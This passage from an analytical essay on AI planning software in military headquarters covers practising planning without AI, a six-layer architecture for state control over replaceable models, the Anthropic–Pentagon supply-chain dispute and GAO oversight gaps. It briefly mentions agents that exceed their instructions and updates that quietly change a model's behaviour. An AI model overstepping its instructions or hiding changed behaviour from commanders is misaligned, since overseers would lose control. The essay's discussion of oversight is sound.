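Staffs should also practice with the AI switched off, so that a commander who loses confidence in the software can do without it. Wilcox and Metcalf say that a staff should immediately stop using AI when it starts to erode their grasp of the plan. But the staff may not notice this happening, so regular exercises without AI seem safer than relying on officers to recognize it. Comparing from year to year how long the staff takes to write an order by hand, and how many serious flaws the order contains, would show whether they were losing the skill.

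This conflicts somewhat with plans for officer education. The staff college's account of its AI wargame, which Delaporte quotes, calls for AI wargames to become the default in all of the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. It also calls for every field officer to learn to validate and override AI results quickly. But officers usually recognize a bad travel time because they have worked out many travel times themselves, and Delaporte warns that less experienced users may come to depend on these tools. A course could have students plan by hand first and introduce the software later, though they would then play fewer wargames.

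### An architecture with replaceable models

Wei and Shu propose building several of these safeguards into the software around a model. They use *decision sovereignty* to mean the state's control over which AI outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, which version runs, what the system refuses or sends to a superior, what it records, and who gives final approval. Their design has six layers. The examples in the last column are invented.

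| Layer | Function | Example for a river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Input and provenance | Labels data with its source and reliability | A bridge's weight limit carries the date of the survey |
| Analytical models | Produce summaries and options | Two suppliers' models each draft a crossing |
| Orchestration | Chooses models and fallbacks, and sends doubtful cases upward | A senior planner gets a draft with low confidence |
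| Constraint and review | Applies the state's own rules | The system holds a plan to destroy a bridge that civilians need |
| Authorization | Requires a designated person's approval | The brigade commander signs the order |
| Audit and rollback | Records what happened and restores earlier versions | The staff returns to last month's model after errors rise |

Suppliers may provide the models, but the state owns the layers that control their use. Every model's output goes into a common format, so the headquarters can replace one model with another without rebuilding the rest. If no replacement is available, the system falls back to a reduced mode. Wei and Shu propose asking before any purchase whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

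The design fits the evidence about Minab and about agents that exceed their instructions, because it records where data came from and keeps models from acting alone. But it is only a proposal, and Wei and Shu report no experiment. They also withhold its inner workings as trade secrets, so outsiders can't test it.

The common format could also narrow the commander's choices. COA-GPT's two permitted commands made most plans with a reserve impossible, and a format designed to make models easy to replace could impose similar limits on all of them. State ownership doesn't guarantee that a commander has control. If a software office in Washington sets the confidence level at which a plan goes to a senior planner, a brigade commander may find that threshold as hard to see or change as one set by a supplier.

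If a headquarters routinely used two models, its officers would not have to learn a new model's errors all at once when they switched, but they would have to know the weaknesses of both.

### What a supplier still controls

Wei and Shu list five ways a supplier can influence military decisions without holding any command authority, none of which requires bad intentions. The supplier can restrict how the model is used, update it, or threaten to withdraw it. It can also know things about the model that the customer can't audit. Finally, officers can gradually adapt their expectations to whatever the dominant model does well.

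The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved at least three measures that keep the power to override effective. Anthropic's contract terms banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on September 25, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

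The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The two-judge majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber." A supplier without a kill switch can't stop a model during an operation, but a customer that wants better models has to accept new training. Freezing one version throughout an operation and testing the next one before adopting it would limit the supplier's influence, though the frozen version would fall behind newer ones.

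An update can be a bigger problem for a commander than a usage limit. A staff can see a published ban and plan around it, but nobody may notice that a new version is slightly more willing to accept casualties. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, made a related distinction when she argued that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions.

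The legal position may change. A California court set aside a separate designation in August, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably will. Even if the Pentagon wins, removing usage limits from contracts won't remove a supplier's influence through training. The 180-day period ended on September 2, and the department had not quite finished moving its classified work that month, so a headquarters cannot yet replace a model during a battle.

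### Whether the Pentagon can carry this out

A brigade commander can tell officers to sketch a plan before using AI or to practice planning without it, but connecting databases, testing each new model and freezing old versions require central staff. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, explains that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads policy on "responsible AI", meaning safe and trustworthy systems, while the military services carry out most of it.

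That office had filled only three of its ten responsible-AI posts by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. An earlier recommendation to define the department's AI workforce remained open, and by September 2025 GAO had received no new information about it.

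In the summer of 2025, GAO asked ten military services and agencies about one AI system each. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten systems are too few to represent the 378 AI uses the Defense Department had counted by February 2026.

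Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) relays two answers that still matter for planning. The Marine Corps respondent said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much wartime planning takes place. The Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. An officer might therefore trace a doubtful figure to the model but be unable to find out how the model produced it.

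These numbers count posts and tasks, so a headquarters could still check its plans well. The Pentagon has also agreed to charter the council and address the staffing. But little else obliges anyone to do this work, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover planning software. The department's January 2026 strategy also prioritizes speed.

### The objection from speed

The main argument against these measures is that an opponent without them will act sooner. Extra review does give a faster enemy extra moves, and an army that adds every safeguard could lose the advantage it bought the software for. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology rejects the choice between safety and performance. He told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI," but this oversimplifies the problem because even a useful review delays action.

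The better reply is that faulty plans cost time as well. The Donovan team nearly lost its game because of the time it spent on a flawed plan. Suppose a two-hour review catches 60 percent of serious flaws. If 30 percent of plans have one, the review saves time on average whenever a flaw would cost more than:

2 ÷ (0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 11 hours

A brigade that sends its tanks to the wrong bridge could easily lose that much time. If only 3 percent of plans are seriously flawed, the figure is 111 hours, and few mistakes would delay a brigade that long. As planning software improves, saving time becomes a weaker reason for review, and commanders will have to justify review by the lives and equipment they could lose to a rare bad plan.

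Many of the measures also take no time from the decision itself. A staff can rehearse stop orders, sort decisions by reversibility and practice without AI long before a war. The objection about time is strongest in missile defense and similar fights. It is much weaker against a half-hour sketch at the start of a 24-hour planning window, particularly if the software has already saved the staff several hours of typing.
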